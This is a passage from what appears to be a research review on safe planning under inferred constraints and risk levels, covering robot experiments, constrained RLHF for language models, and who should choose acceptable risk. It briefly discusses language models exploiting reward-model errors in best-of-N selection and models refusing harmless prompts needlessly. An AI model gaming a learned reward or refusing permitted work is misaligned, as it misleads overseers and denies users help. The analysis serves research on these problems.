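| 0.5 | 10.00 m | 10.00 m | 50% |
| 0.1 | 7.44 m | 8.72 m | 26% |
| 0.01 | 5.35 m | 7.67 m | 12% |
| 0.001 | 3.82 m | 6.91 m | 6% |

Better knowledge is worth most to a cautious robot. At δ = 0.5 it is worth nothing, because the robot ignores the spread.

These gains are averages. New data also moves the posterior's mean by a different amount in each building. If the original posterior was right, the new mean varies between buildings with a standard deviation of about 1.7 m. In 9% of buildings, the better-informed robot therefore stops before 5.35 m, usually because the edge is close.

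### Shifts that only look like shifts

Narrowing the posterior improves the real frontier only if the data justify it. If a poor approximation halves the spread, only the nominal frontier moves. The robot also stops at 7.67 m and reports a 1% risk, but it crosses the edge in 12% of buildings.

Correcting a posterior doesn't always move the real frontier either. With the right spread, the overconfident robot would stop at 3.02 m at δ = 0.01, but the engineer could have got the same distance by adjusting δ, as in the previous section. When a policy is just a distance, the correction only changes which δ gives which distance.

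Correcting the posterior can improve both reward and compliance with the rule when the robot has several ways to be cautious. At δ = 0.05, the two-route robot earns 6 points and breaks the rule on every trip with the wrong posterior, but with the right one it takes the short cut, earns 10 points and never breaks the rule.

### Learning while acting

An agent can gather information about the constraint as it works. Chou and colleagues (2020) also updated the posterior during each run. When a sensor reading contradicted some candidate constraints, the planner removed them, rescaled the probabilities of the rest and planned again.

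For example, the drone with the unknown payload had a single demonstration, which proved that a squared control effort of up to 97.85 was safe, but the true limit could be anywhere up to 100. All the candidate constraints were equally likely. The drone's first plan flew over every possible obstacle, at the risk of exceeding the control limit, and obeyed 69% of the candidates. After a violation, the drone switched to a plan that obeyed 55% of the remaining candidates. The next three backup plans obeyed 56%, 74% and 98% of the candidates still left.

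These percentages imply an average of 0.53 violations per task, close to the measured 0.54. Because the true constraints came from the planner's own candidates, the match confirms only that its arithmetic is correct. A second planner with the same posterior sampled constraints and looked for a plan that satisfied all of them, adding more until no such plan existed. It averaged 1.30 violations, so how a planner uses its posterior can also shift the frontier.

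The drone gains much of its knowledge by breaking the rule. A sensor that detects the constraint from a distance avoids this. If the edge robot could see the edge from 2 m away and brake within that distance, it could drive almost to the edge in every building and never cross it. In the maze test, the quadrotor had a laser scanner with a 2 m range. Its planner routed it through a doubtful region only if it could see the region from an earlier point on the path and still stop in time.

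The robot arm experiment gives the most direct measure of how much demonstrations help. With two demonstrations, the arm moved its joints through 8.19 radians to get past the shelf. Without them, the same type of planner needed 18.24 radians and bumped into the shelf several more times. The planner with demonstrations did better on both sides of the trade-off, but it also assumed that obstacles are boxes, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

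The method also corrected a wrong model. The arm hit a box on the lower shelf that its candidate constraints didn't include, and no single box could explain the contact, the demonstrations and the free space the arm had already crossed. The method then switched to constraints made of two boxes and replanned. It makes this switch only when the evidence rules out every candidate, so a wrong constraint that fits all the evidence so far stays in the belief.

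### Getting more out of demonstrations

The 2021 Gaussian process method depends on finding the points where the demonstrators touched the hidden boundary. Chou and colleagues found them by testing whether the path could still be locally optimal if the unknown constraint had no influence at a given time step. A car that curves only because it can't turn more sharply therefore produces no false boundary. The method also discards points where another boundary direction would explain the path equally well.

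As in the earlier car test, the researchers added a buffer around the estimated boundary. Widening the buffer is like lowering δ for each state separately.

| Buffer (standard deviations) | Equivalent δ per state | Cup: wrongly safe | Cup: wrongly unsafe | Tree: wrongly safe | Tree: wrongly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.004% | 0.02% | 0.59% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 16% | 0 | 1.3% | 0.06% | 11.1% |
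| 2 | 2.3% | 0 | 3.5% | 0.004% | 31.4% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 0 | 4.7% | 0 | 37.8% |

Caution has a much smaller downside for the cup than for the tree, probably because the cup's demonstrators wiped along its inner and outer surfaces, which placed boundary points almost everywhere, while the 25 flights around the tree left gaps. The location of demonstrations therefore matters as well as their number, whose importance the Blocked Walker experiments showed.

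The choice of model also matters. A neural network trained on the same boundary points wrongly marked 53% of states as safe for the cup and 23% for the tree. These error rates are for the constraint maps, not for policies planned with them. The paper reports planned paths only at a safety probability of 0.9, so it doesn't show how reward and violations change with δ.

People can also supply information that safe demonstrations lack. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, had a person sort demonstrations into groups such as good, bad and very bad. Three groups of 60 demonstrations give 10,800 pairwise comparisons. The method searches for constraints and penalties under which better groups earn more reward. At each step it switches one possible constraint on or off, or changes its penalty, and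 tends to keep changes that make the rankings more probable.

Rankings don't show how much worse one group is than another, so the person also estimates the relative gaps. For example, they might estimate that the step from bad to very bad is about four times as large as the step from good to bad. The researchers then adjust the model until the inferred rewards roughly match those proportions.

In two simulated running tasks, the method's squared error in locating a line that the robot shouldn't cross was 0.07 for HalfCheetah and 0.20 for Ant. The earlier method by Gaurav and colleagues had errors of 69.7 and 103.4. The true lines were at 8 and 10, so errors of that size put the inferred line near the robot's starting position, leaving almost no room to run. The new method was also six to seven times faster because it doesn't train a new policy for each candidate constraint. But it had 100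 demonstrations labelled as bad, while the earlier method had 200 unlabelled ones, some of which broke the rule.

Papadimitriou and Brown evaluate the inferred constraint but don't report a frontier for policies that use it. Their algorithm returns the single most probable constraint, though they suggest using the full posterior to design safer policies. The algorithm also represents constraints as penalties, which has the drawbacks discussed earlier.

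Bad demonstrations may be too dangerous to collect, so in October 2026 Zhang and colleagues proposed generating them. They fit a model of the system's movement to the expert's recordings and use it to find nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward. Because the expert didn't take these trajectories, the method treats them as evidence of forbidden behaviour. If an expert robot stops at 9 m when, according to the model, it could have earned more by driving to 9.5 m, then 9.5 m is probably off limits. The method also penalises any constraint under which the expert's own path would not be locally optimal.

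The paper reports safer policies from less data than existing methods that learn from fixed recordings. The synthetic examples are only as accurate as the movement model, which was trained on expert driving alone. If the wheels would really have slipped at 9.5 m, the expert's decision to stop at 9 m is not evidence of a rule. An expert who stopped early out of habit would also mislead the method.

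### Scoring steps instead of trajectories

An agent can also be too cautious because of how it combines its doubts. Multiplying a feasibility score over every step makes long trajectories look forbidden, as the earlier discussion of long tasks showed. SafeQIL, the algorithm in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, scores each step separately. A network estimates the probability φ that a state resembles the demonstrated ones. The step then counts as roughly

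φ · (task reward) + (1 − φ) · ln φ.

Suppose a trajectory has 1,000 steps worth 1 point each, and φ is 0.01 for one unfamiliar step and 1 for the rest. Multiplying the φ values gives the whole trajectory a feasibility of 0.01. Under SafeQIL's scoring, the unfamiliar step contributes about −4.6 points, and the trajectory still earns about 994. The agent can therefore take one unfamiliar step and then return to familiar ones.

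The same leniency lets an agent cross a forbidden strip if the short cut gains enough. To limit this, SafeQIL caps the value of an unfamiliar state at the estimated value of the closest demonstrated one. (The printed formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, so it is probably a misprint.)

The paper tests SafeQIL on four tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robots that must avoid hazards. Each method learned from 40 demonstrations that people recorded with a keyboard, and the results are averages over three random seeds. The table gives reward, then cost, which counts safety violations. SAC is a standard algorithm that ignores the constraint, VICRL learns a posterior over constraints, and SAC-GAIL imitates the demonstrators.

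| Task | SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press a button | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than SAC on every task, but its trade-off between reward and cost varied. On the circling task, VICRL earned nearly the same reward as SafeQIL at about a fifth of the cost. On the pushing task, SAC-GAIL kept a positive reward, and the paper describes SAC-GAIL's trade-off as better than SafeQIL's. On the goal-reaching task, SafeQIL had the lowest cost of any method, 30% below SAC's, but its reward was 81% lower than SAC's. On the button-pressing task, SafeQIL's cost had a mean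 of 70 and a standard deviation of 73, so three seeds give little information about a typical run.

The human column shows that people earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, with zero constraint cost. The learned agents are therefore well short of the best achievable trade-off, and much of the reward they give up is not necessary for safety.

### Comparing frontiers instead of points

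The table reports one reward and one cost for each method on each task. On the pushing task, SAC-GAIL gets a higher reward and SafeQIL violates the constraint less, so their ranking depends on how much a violation matters. The two results may lie on the same trade-off frontier.

The ratio described earlier, of the percentage drop in cost to the percentage drop in reward, doesn't solve the problem. On the circling task, the ratio is 1.78 for VICRL and 1.71 for SafeQIL. The two methods look almost equal, although one has five times the other's cost, because both costs are small compared with SAC's 392.

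A method that does better on both measures at one risk level may have the worse frontier at others. Suppose two methods estimate the edge in each building, and the robot stops a fixed margin short of the estimate. Method A's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 m in every building. Method B's have a standard deviation of 1 m in nine buildings out of ten, but 4 m in the tenth, where no demonstrator went near the edge. If the edges average 10 m, the robot's average stopping points are as follows.

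| Real violation rate | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.08 m | 8.53 m |
| 5% | 7.53 m | 7.98 m |
| 1% | 6.51 m | 4.87 m |

The curves cross between 5% and 1%. Testing A at a 10% rate and B at 9% would show that B goes further, about 8.45 m, and violates the constraint less often, but an engineer who needs a 1% rate should still choose A.

A fair test compares whole curves:

1. Give every method the same demonstrations, training time and tuning effort.
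2. Run each method at several levels of caution. A method without a risk level needs another setting, such as the weight on SafeQIL's safety term.
3. Measure reward and violations under the true constraint in new episodes, not the ones used to choose the settings.
4. Compare rewards at equal real violation rates, over the range of rates that matters for the task, and show the variation between seeds.

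Comparing methods at the same δ instead of the same violation rate would be unfair, because an overconfident method earns more by breaking the rule more often. Measured points rarely have exactly the same violation rate, but drawing a straight line between neighbouring points is valid when the rate is an average over trips, because an engineer can mix the two policies, as in the two-route example.

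With five methods, five settings, three seeds and four tasks, the sweep takes 300 training runs instead of the 60 needed for a single setting. Some of these runs may already exist, because researchers usually try several settings before reporting the best one. The SafeQIL experiments, for instance, tuned a regularisation coefficient separately for each task. Publishing the results for every value tried would give a rough frontier with little extra computation.

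## Does the same trade-off appear in language models trained against a learned cost?

Language models also have to follow rules that nobody has written down in full. Developers can't list every harmful answer, so they ask people to compare answers and train a network, known as a cost model, on those judgements to score harm. The cost model serves as the inferred constraint, and the language model is trained to be as helpful as possible while limiting the learned cost. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 add a risk level to this limit. The trade-off appears in some of their results, but the risk level usually covers variation between answers, not uncertainty about what counts as harmful.

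### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to give answers with a high reward. A single reward hides any conflict between helpfulness and harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore collected separate comparisons for each and trained a reward model r and a cost model c. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, the cost model assumes that

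P(people judge y₁ more harmful than y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(c(x, y₂) − c(x, y₁))).

Training then maximises the language model's average reward subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ ε, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. A Lagrange multiplier, the slope of the frontier described earlier, rises or falls during training to enforce the limit. After three rounds, the model was more helpful and less harmful than at the start.

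Unlike the car's setting, this one usually has a single cost model instead of a posterior over rules. Each episode is a prompt and an answer, so the model doesn't plan through a sequence of states. The limit applies to the average cost, not the probability of a violation. Language models have the advantage that annotators see harmful answers, whereas safe demonstrations contain no violations.

A language model can satisfy a limit on average cost and still give harmful answers. If nine answers have a cost of −2 each and a tenth has a cost of 15, the average is −0.3, which satisfies a limit of zero although one answer in ten is harmful. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) accepts this on the grounds that keeping every possible answer below the limit is too hard to solve with neural networks.

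### Confidence that the average is within the limit

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a confidence level. Their method, HC-RLHF, reserves some prompts for a final test and trains on the rest under a deliberately strict limit, adding a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. The multiple is larger for smaller values of δ, the probability of returning a model whose average cost is really too high. The method then computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost for the reserved prompts, and returns no model if the bound exceeds the limit. As in the supervised trials described earlier, δ describes the reliability of the test, not the share of harmful answers.

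The failure-rate experiment used only δ = 0.1, which allows a 10% chance of failure. In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, HC-RLHF never returned a model above the cost limit. A method that failed 10% of the time would match this result in only 4% of such experiments, so the result supports the claim that HC-RLHF fails at most 10% of the time. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials can't show whether the test would reject a model above the limit.

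The researchers also varied the cost limit with another small model, Llama3.2-3B. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. They ran one trial per limit and reported only whether each model passed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the stricter limits reduced helpfulness.

HC-RLHF's answers were often more helpful than Safe RLHF's, despite the stricter limit. On prompts where both gave a safe answer, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher 70% of the time with Llama3.2-3B and 92% with Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-4, used as a separate judge on 100 unseen prompts, rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30. A stricter limit can't raise the best achievable average reward, so Safe RLHF's training probably didn't reach the best model its looser limit allowed.

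### Weighting the most harmful answers

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrained the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Their method, RAD, samples answers from the model in training and from a reference model, sorts each set by cost and compares them rank by rank. Wherever the model in training has the lower cost, the gap counts towards a required total. Ranks where its cost is higher don't reduce the total, so the model can meet the requirement through large reductions at some ranks even if its costs are higher at others.

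A weighting function sets how much each rank counts. Equal weights correspond to the average cost, CVaR weights count only the most harmful answers, and other weightings lie in between. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings and three random seeds each, using BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harm. The table gives the share of answers that the cost model rated safe and the helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF. For the last column, GPT-4o-mini judged answers to prompts from HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts. The column gives the share of prompts on which RAD's answer was less harmful than Safe RLHF's, then the share on which it was more harmful.

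| Weighting | Safe answers | Helpfulness | HarmBench: less / more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| Equal weights | 92% | Similar | 38% / 40% |
| Single quantile | 88% | Lower | 40% / 32% |
| Linear | 94% | Lower | 34% / 29% |
| Wang | 96% | Similar | 25% / 26% |
| Power | 96% | Similar | 30% / 21% |
| Exponential | 96% | Similar | 28% / 20% |
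| CVaR | 97% | Lower | 29% / 25% |

The CVaR model gave the most safe answers and lost helpfulness, as the frontier would predict. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's because the constraint applied only to the tail. But the power and exponential weightings gained three points of safety with no clear loss of helpfulness, while the single-quantile weighting did worse than Safe RLHF on both measures. The single-quantile result had a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds. The experiment used one setting per weighting, so it compares kinds of caution and doesn't trace a trade-off curve.

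The meaning of "safe" is also uncertain, because comparisons alone can't determine which cost should count as zero. The comparison formula depends only on differences between costs, so adding the same number to the cost of every answer to a prompt doesn't change its result. Dai and colleagues dealt with this by adding training terms that raise the costs of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out but still treats a cost above zero as harmful. In the RAD experiments, the reference model's average cost was about zero, so "safe" may mean little more than less harmful than the reference model's average.

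### Varying the CVaR level

The most direct sweep is in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, with CVaR applied to the reward, so the method has no separate cost limit. For comparison, they trained an earlier risk-averse method at five fixed risk levels and measured the average score over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers. A higher score means less harm, according to a cost model, on the harm task and more positive sentiment on the film-review task.

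| Risk level δ in training | Harm task, worst 20% | Harm task, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 5.47 | 9.16 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 7.01 | 9.12 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

On the review task, lowering δ improved the worst answers but worsened the broader average. The standard deviations across five seeds were about 0.25, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the individual values. On the harm task, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.1 raised the worst-20% score by almost three points without lowering the broader average. But that score measures only harm, so a bland, unhelpful answer could score well, and the table can't show whether the cautious models became less useful.

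Liu and colleagues then trained one model that takes the level as an input. At δ = 0.2, a level it hadn't trained on, it scored 8.54 on the harm task, compared with 8.58 for a model trained at that level. An untrained model given the level in its prompt scored only 0.98. A developer can therefore adjust this kind of caution after training. The Blocked Walker experiments didn't test whether this is possible for robots. The level covers randomness in the model's answers, so it is closer to Xu and Liu's CVaR constraint than to a risk level over a posterior.

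### A chance constraint with no visible trade-off

Further training on a new task can make a model less safe. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, used a chance constraint to prevent this. They took 5,000 examples of safe answers and measured how much the loss on each one rose during the new training. The loss is higher when the model gives the answer a lower probability. The constraint allowed the loss to rise by more than 0.1 on at most a share δ of the examples. They varied δ while training Qwen-3.5-4B to classify the sentiment of sentences.

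| Risk level δ | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31.3% | 92.0% |
| 0.05 | 32.0% | 92.0% |
| 0.1 | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| 0.2 | 31.4% | 93.0% |

The harmful-answer rate barely changed, and the differences were smaller than the roughly 3-point variation between seeds in the main experiments. The method's approximation of the chance constraint probably explains much of this. Counting examples over a threshold gives no useful gradient, so the researchers replaced the count with the average of max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0), where Δ is the rise in an example's loss. This simplifies to max(10Δ, 0), so the constraint limits the average rise to δ/10. Even at δ = 0.2 the allowed average is only 0.02, whereas a true chance constraint would let a fifth of the examples get worse without limit. All four settings were therefore near the cautious end. The task was also easy, which left little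 accuracy to lose.

The sweep also shows that a stated risk level may be a poor guide to harm. At δ = 0.05, the model still gave harmful answers to about a third of the test prompts. The constraint only limits how much worse the model can get than the starting model, which gave harmful answers to 35% of them.

Entesari and Fazlyab found a clearer trade-off on arithmetic word problems, a harder task. At δ = 0.05, the constrained model gave harmful answers to 36% of test prompts, compared with 64% for the unconstrained model, but it solved 27% of the problems, compared with 63%. They didn't vary δ on this task.

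### Caution when choosing between answers

Developers can also apply caution after training, when a system chooses among possible answers. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) combines a primary model that scores answers for helpfulness with a more cautious guardian model, and calibrates a threshold for choosing between them. The test used 3,552 prompts for which the more helpful of two answers was not the safer one. Across six risk budgets from 0.10 to 0.60, the method traced a frontier between helpfulness and harm, and the average measured loss stayed within every budget. It also beat random switching between the two models. This result is the clearest match with the caution–violation frontier, but the method needs calibration prompts already labeled for harm. *MultiRisk* (2025) reports similarly smooth trade-offs with two limits on harm scores and one on uncertainty.

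Pessimistic best-of-N sampling comes closer to planning under an uncertain model. In ordinary best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the system selects the one with the highest score from a reward model. As N grows, the selected answer is more often an unusual one that scores well because of the reward model's errors, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reduced the scores of unfamiliar answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. It predicts poorly on unusual ones, so its error serves as a measure of uncertainty.

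One experiment varied the weight on caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on grade-school maths problems. At a weight of 0 the method chooses an answer using the reward model alone, and at a weight of 1 it ignores the reward model and picks the most familiar-looking answer.

| Weight on caution | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
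| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

Accuracy peaked at a weight of 0.8 and fell only slightly beyond it. On BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks unlike the maths problems used to train the small network, ignoring the reward model did best. Accuracy at N = 512 was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with both and 22.1% with caution alone. Extreme caution does little damage here because a typical answer is often as good as any other. The experiment measures correct answers, not harm, and the weight isn't a probability. Still, as in the trash-collecting experiment by Javed and colleagues, some caution towards an uncertain reward improved the true result.

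### Needless refusal

A language model that refuses every request gives no harmful answers, just as a robot that never moves violates no constraints. Benchmarks of needless refusal therefore count how often a model declines harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. Harmful prompts, tested separately, show how often it gives harmful answers. Neither rate means much alone, because a model can get a perfect score on one by refusing everything or on the other by answering everything.

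The two rates also apply to very different numbers of prompts. Suppose 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful, and a stricter setting lowers the harmful-answer rate from 5% to 1% but raises the needless-refusal rate from 0.5% to 2%. It would prevent 40 harmful answers and add about 15,000 needless refusals, or about 375 for each harmful answer prevented. Benchmark rates can't directly replace these invented ones, because benchmarks concentrate on borderline prompts and will usually show more needless refusals than ordinary use would.

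The main experiments on confidence and CVaR levels don't report refusals of harmless prompts. The lower helpfulness of RAD's CVaR model might come from more refusals or from vaguer answers, and the reward model can't distinguish the two. The over-cautious end of the frontier is therefore largely unmeasured for these methods.

### What carries over to robots

The direction of the trade-off carries over best to language models, since guarding against the worst outcomes can lower the average whether those outcomes are answers or trips. The best-of-N results also support the warning that a planner will exploit errors in a learned model. Neither finding depends on how many states the agent plans through.

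The experiments provide much weaker evidence about uncertainty over the constraint. If a cost model wrongly scores a kind of harmful answer as harmless, lowering δ doesn't help, because even the tail of the cost distribution comes from the wrong scores. Most of these studies also measure harm with a learned model, sometimes the same one used in training, so they can't show whether a stated level matches the harm people would see. The tests with separate judges, such as HarmBench with GPT-4o-mini, partly address this, but they compare models rather than check whether a model meets its stated level.

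A closer test would train many cost models on different samples of the human comparisons and treat them as a posterior. The language model would have to satisfy all but a share δ of them, and people would judge its answers to harmful and harmless prompts at several values of δ. This would repeat the Blocked Walker sweep for language models, with needless refusals shown on the same plot.

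## Who should set the risk level?

Calibration can make a planner's 1% risk level mean one violation in a hundred runs, but it doesn't determine whether that rate is acceptable. Choosing the rate means deciding how much reward to give up to prevent a violation. The engineers who deploy the agent, the people who gave the demonstrations, the people the agent might harm, a regulator or the agent itself could make that decision. Whoever makes it needs to know beforehand how much reward the agent would give up at each risk level.

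### The price a level implies

Lowering δ from 1% to 0.1% makes the robot near the edge stop 1.53 m earlier, which loses 1.53 points per run. Over 1,000 runs in different buildings, the robot loses 1,530 points and avoids 9 crossings, or 170 points per crossing avoided. An engineer who picks 0.1% over 1% is implicitly treating a crossing as at least as bad as losing 170 points.

| Change in δ | Points given up per run | Crossings prevented per 1,000 runs | Points per crossing prevented |
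|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 10% | 2.56 | 400 | 6 |
| 10% to 1% | 2.09 | 90 | 23 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 1.53 | 9 | 170 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 1.26 | 0.9 | 1,400 |

These estimates of points lost per crossing prevented are only as accurate as the posterior. For the robot with the overconfident posterior, lowering the risk level from 1% to 0.1% actually prevents 41 crossings per 1,000 runs and loses about 37 points for each one. Overconfidence makes that loss per crossing look more than four times as large as it is.

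### The people who deploy the agent

Most methods in this field leave the choice to the user. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, who infer constraints, say practical considerations usually determine the confidence level. Brown and colleagues, who study uncertain rewards, also take the risk tolerance from the user and argue that it should depend on the application. A car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road should treat it as a hazard, but an unfamiliar floor pattern is much less of a concern for a vacuuming robot. The deployer usually knows best what a violation would damage, and courts can hold the deployer responsible.

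However, the deployer may not bear the harm. Suppose a crossing does 1,000 points of damage to people below the edge, and the firm that owns the robot pays for a tenth of it. The firm does best at δ = 0.7%, where the slope of the frontier equals its own loss of 100 points. If it paid for all the damage, it would choose 0.06%. Compared with that level, 0.7% gains the firm 1.6 m per run and exposes the people below to about 13 times the risk.

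Full liability would remove this incentive only if victims could detect and prove every violation. The advice to accept a lower confidence level when a policy gets too little reward has the same weakness, because whoever set the reward target also gets to loosen the constraint. Brown and colleagues add that users may make or interpret such trade-offs incorrectly, and that a policy optimised for robustness may not match a person's idea of safe behaviour.

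### The people who gave the demonstrations

McPherson and colleagues instead infer the expert's risk tolerance together with the constraint. Their expert knows which states are forbidden but can't fully control where an action leads. For each forbidden state x, a threshold ψ(x) limits the probability that a single action leads there. The method sets ψ(x) to the highest probability of landing in x among the actions the expert took, and raises it if necessary so that every neighbouring state keeps at least one allowed action.

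The estimated threshold is usually the largest risk the expert took, because a lower threshold would forbid something the expert did, and a higher one would make the demonstrations less probable by permitting more behaviour that the expert never showed. The expert might have accepted more risk. The estimate also applies to single actions, so the risk over a whole task can be much higher.

Their experiment fixes the threshold at 25%, so it doesn't test this step, and its design would make such a test uninformative. The simulated expert moves across a grid in eight directions, and 10% of the time it slips in one of the seven directions it didn't choose. An action aimed at a neighboring forbidden cell has a 90% chance of reaching it, while an action aimed at any other neighboring cell has a 1.4% chance of slipping into the forbidden one. Every threshold from 1.4% to just under 90% permits the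 same actions, so experts with tolerances of 2% and 80% would behave identically.

Even when the tolerance does affect behaviour, a cautious expert with a lenient constraint can look like a bold expert with a strict one. Suppose an expert is driving a robot and knows where the edge is. The robot's wheels slip by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the expert always aims to stop at 9 m. The rows below are equally good explanations of this behaviour.

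| Expert's tolerance for crossing | Position of the edge | Where the expert would aim if the slip were 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.64 m | 8.36 m |
| 1% | 10.16 m | 7.84 m |
| 0.1% | 10.55 m | 7.45 m |

Separating these explanations takes demonstrations on a more slippery floor, not just more of them on the same floor. If the expert aims for x₁ when the slip is s₁ and x₂ when it is s₂, then z(δ) = (x₂ − x₁) / (s₂ − s₁), and the edge is at x₁ − s₁ z(δ). This estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the true tolerance is 1% and the measured x₂ − x₁ is off by up to 10 cm, the estimated tolerance can be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.7%.

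In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) prove similar results for an expert with a known reward and no constraint. They represent the expert's attitude to risk with a utility function, which gives the value the expert places on each possible total reward. Demonstrations from one environment usually fit many utility functions, and two of these can lead to completely different policies in another environment. Observing the expert's optimal behaviour in every possible environment would identify the function uniquely. In an environment without randomness, the attitude to risk doesn't affect behaviour, so demonstrations there give no information about it.

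Well-chosen questions can reveal more about a person's attitude to risk than passive observation. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a single choice can distinguish any number of candidate attitudes. For five candidates, the question needs five options and eleven possible outcomes, arranged so that each attitude leads to a different choice. However, *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that people may refuse to take part if the informative options are very risky for them.

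### What drivers' behaviour reveals

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) tested whether they could infer people's attitudes to random events on the road. They extended a method by Majumdar and colleagues that models a person as preparing for the worst distribution in a set. The person ignores risk if the set contains only the true probability distribution, and prepares for the worst possible event if it contains every distribution. CVaR is the special case where the set includes only distributions within Xu and Liu's 1/δ limit on each probability.

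Ten people in a driving simulator followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead had a 30% chance each of doing nothing, accelerating or braking, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. The researchers fitted a model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another minute. Some participants stayed very close, while one kept about six car lengths away on average. For that cautious driver, the model predicted the distance between the cars about 22% better than one that ignored risk.

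The inferred set for this driver gave braking a probability between about 50% and 85%, although the true figure was 30%. A CVaR set always includes the true probabilities, so no CVaR level describes this driver. Nobody had told the participants the probabilities, so the driver may have been cautious, may have overestimated how often the other car braked, or both. An engineer who copied the driver's apparent risk tolerance could be copying a mistaken belief.

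One reason to copy the demonstrators' risk level is that they know the task and often risk their own safety, so their choices show how much risk they accept. But demonstrators disagree with one another, and one person's tolerance may not be a single number. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 people, including members of their lab, what they would do in a small game with money as the reward. Ten of them changed their choices depending on how much they had already won. Brown and colleagues avoid matching the demonstrator's attitude to risk, partly so that the agent can be safer than the demonstrations.

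An expert who knows a constraint shows how much risk of breaking it by chance they accept, but never has to decide what to do when unsure what the constraint is. Using the expert's 1% as δ over a posterior on constraints therefore applies their tolerance for chance violations to uncertainty about the constraint itself.

The scale at which a machine works also matters, for reasons beyond the number of trips it makes. A million drivers who each make 1,000 trips a year and accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision per trip will have about 10,000 collisions a year. A fleet of a million cars making the same number of trips with the same tolerance will have as many. However, the drivers share the danger, whereas the fleet's operator may not be in any of its cars. The drivers' mistakes are also largely independent, while cars running the same software may make the same mistakes.

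### The people exposed to the harm

When a car follows another closely, its passengers arrive sooner, while the people in the car ahead gain nothing and bear part of the risk. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts dangers that people choose more freely, such as a fatty diet, with those that others tend to impose on them, such as liquefied natural gas. The risk is closer to a chosen one for the passengers and to an imposed one for the people ahead. A planner could use a stricter risk level for people outside the car than for its passengers.

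Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, goes further and starts from a right not to be exposed to risk at all. Taken literally, this right would require δ = 0 and stop nearly every activity. Hansson therefore allows exposure when it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. The driver ahead might accept a 1% level because they also benefit from riding in cars that use it. Someone who never rides in one has less reason to accept it, unless they gain in some other way.

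One alternative is that the right no longer applies below some small probability, and a fixed δ sets such a limit. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, argues that nobody has proposed a credible way to derive this limit, and that it is implausible to set one without considering the benefits.

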